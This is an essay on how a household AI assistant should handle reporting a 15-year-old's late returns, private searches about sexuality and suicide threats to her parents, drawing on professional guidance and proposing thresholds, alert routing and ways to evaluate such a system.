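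The committee is wary of software that infers children's emotions, which is a good reason not to send parents a weekly estimate of their daughter's mood. It is less clear whether that caution should extend to suicide alerts, which also depend on judging her state of mind. An alert based on a plain statement that she intends to kill herself is easier to defend than one based on her tone of voice.

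General Comment No. 25 guides governments, so it doesn't bind companies directly, and the United States has never ratified the convention. The committee says that children should be able to object to surveillance in commercial, educational and care settings. A household assistant is a commercial product that parents operate at home, and the guidance doesn't specify which of those facts matters more.

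Professional bodies are more willing to recommend monitoring. Fox News reports that in 2023 the American Psychological Association advised adults to review the social media of children aged 10 to 14, while respecting their need for privacy and allowing more autonomy over time. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends active monitoring that grants autonomy for those aged about 14 to 17, with regular conversations and rules that teenagers help to write. It defines monitoring as setting expectations, keeping track of the child and responding consistently to broken rules. An assistant can do the tracking, but parents have to do most of the work of setting expectations and responding. Clinicians at the Child Mind Institute say in *How Much Should You Monitor Your Teen’s Social Media?* that maturity and temperament matter more than age, which is a reason not to have settings change automatically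 on a birthday.

Product designers have less guidance. According to the UNC School of Education (2025), the American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory on AI says that developers must prioritize features that protect adolescents from exploitation, manipulation and the loss of real-world relationships. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *A Child-Friendly Digital World* (2026) calls on companies to make safety and privacy the default, involve teenagers and families in design, and have child-safety teams report directly to company leaders. These recommendations are sound, but designers still have to choose between safety and privacy when the two conflict.

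### What an assistant should report about a 15-year-old

A household assistant might run a family's home cameras, answer questions and be able to read a 15-year-old girl's messages. It could tell her parents that she came home late, searched for information about sexuality, or threatened to kill herself. The following settings are one reasonable way to handle these cases, though the exact times are judgements that no study has tested.

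| Decision | Late return | Search about sexuality | Suicide threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report it? | Only if she doesn't answer a message | No | Yes |
| To whom? | Her first, then a parent | Nobody | An adult the family chose in advance, usually a parent |
| What notice? | A 15-minute warning, during which she can prevent the report | The family knows from the start that these searches stay private | She knows the rule from the start, and the assistant tells her when it applies |
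| At what threshold? | 30 minutes after the time the family agreed | None | A clear statement of current intent, a plan or an attempt |
| Main reason | Research on warnings and on what teenagers accept | Confidentiality, and the danger of outing her | The severity of a missed case |

If the girl is late, the assistant should message her before it tells anyone else. If she replies that she is safe on a delayed bus, it should do nothing more, and her parents can still ask her about it in the morning. In one driving trial, warnings to teenagers reduced speeding even without a report to parents, and Belgian teenagers thought it fair for a parent to check on someone who was late and not answering. Neither study tested curfews, but both support contacting her first. If she doesn't reply, the assistant should tell her parents that the cameras have no record of her coming in, not that she is out,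 because she may have used the back door. It should also leave out who was with her when she was last on camera.

The parents who most need the assistant are those who are asleep or at work, and they need it to notice an emergency more than to record every ten-minute delay. Some parents will still object that they have a right to know when their 15-year-old gets home, and they do have a strong claim to set a curfew.

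The search about sexuality needs no threshold because better detection would not make a report more useful. Looking for information is not a danger, and a report could out her to parents who might reject her or worse. School software may already have outed some students, although nobody knows how often. The decision therefore rests mainly on a value, her right to look for information in confidence, and the designers should not offer parents a setting that overrides that right.

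To keep a teenager's search private, the assistant must not send her parents an alert, include the search in daily summaries or any history they can open, or use it to choose advertisements for the living-room television. Supportive parents will lose a chance to help, but the assistant can answer her question accurately and suggest that she talk to an adult she trusts. If an adult stranger is asking her for sexual photos, the assistant can respond to the stranger's behaviour, which is the danger, without reporting what she has searched for.

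A suicide threat justifies alerting parents because a missed case could be fatal, even though nobody has shown that alerts save lives. Nearly a third of surveyed parents who used MMGuardian first learned of a risk from an alert. By default, the assistant should look for threats only in what a 15-year-old says to it, since her age alone doesn't justify scanning all her conversations with friends. The family could extend this to her messages if she agrees or has recently harmed herself, and she should know in either case. This default will miss some threats, and a designer who puts less weight on privacy could reasonably choose differently.

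When a teenage girl writes something ambiguous, such as a joke about dying of homework, the assistant should ask what she means and offer a crisis line. If she states a suicide plan, it should tell her that it is contacting the chosen adult. She should be able to add an explanation but not cancel the alert, since a girl in danger might say she was joking. A trained reviewer could remove many false alarms, but if nobody can review the alert within about ten minutes, it should go out anyway. The alert should give the time and the kind of statement, without a transcript, and tell the adult to ask her directly about suicide and lock away medicines. If she appears to have already taken an overdose, the assistant should also call emergency services.

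The family should choose a second adult at the start, such as an aunt, in case a parent is unavailable or poses the danger. The teenager should be able to change that choice without the system notifying the parents. If the teenager has described violence at home, the alert should go to the second adult. If there is no second adult, a person trained in child protection should decide whom to contact.

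### What to measure before and after launch

Missed cases are the hardest errors to count because they produce no alert. Common Sense Media currently expects AI products, before launch, to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, on the principle of "vigilance rather than precision". The assistant's designers could adopt that figure, though it still allows one miss in 20. To be 95% confident of meeting it, they would need 59 test disclosures with no misses, or 93 with one miss. The disclosures should come from different teenagers and include slang and other languages, because 59 versions of the same sentence would reveal little about how the assistant handles other wording.

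After launch, reviewers could, with the families' permission, examine a random sample of conversations that triggered no alert. Researchers could also ask teenagers in confidence whether they had thought about suicide that month, then check how many of those who told the assistant so triggered an alert. They would need a plan for helping anyone who reported being in danger.

Designers should count false alarms per family as well as per message. If a girl types as much as the hospitalised teenagers in the phone study, an assistant limited to one false alarm per family per year could wrongly flag only one in 42,000 of her entries. They should also report the share of alerts that were correct, using the teenager's own account as well as the parent's.

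To measure disclosure, researchers should ask teenagers how often they tell a parent about a problem without being asked, and ask separately about secrets. They should do this before the family turns on the assistant, and again three months and a year later. If alerts fell while secrecy rose, that would suggest teenagers had learned to avoid the software.

**Trust** should be measured by asking the teenagers themselves, and neither their parents nor the company's sales staff should be able to see the answers. Families who stop using the assistant should stay in the study, because they may be the ones it harmed. A trial that randomly assigned families to either a version that reports to parents or one that only prompts the teenager would need about 400 teenagers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.2 standard deviations. Both versions could keep the suicide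 alerts so that nobody lost that protection.

Testing whether the alerts themselves prevent suicide attempts would require a larger trial. If the share of teenagers who report an attempt each year fell from 9% to 6%, a trial would need roughly 1,200 teenagers per group to detect the change. Detecting a fall to 8.1% would take about 15,000 per group. A company with millions of customers could recruit that many, but an independent ethics board would have to decide what protection the comparison group should get.

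The company should keep a separate record of harm that follows alerts, including punishment, violence, outing, police visits and involuntary hospital stays. It could contact the teenager a week and a month after each alert, through a channel her parents can't open, to ask what happened and whether she got help. Before launch, it should also decide how much harm would make it change the alert threshold or withdraw the feature, and give an outside safety board the power to enforce that decision.
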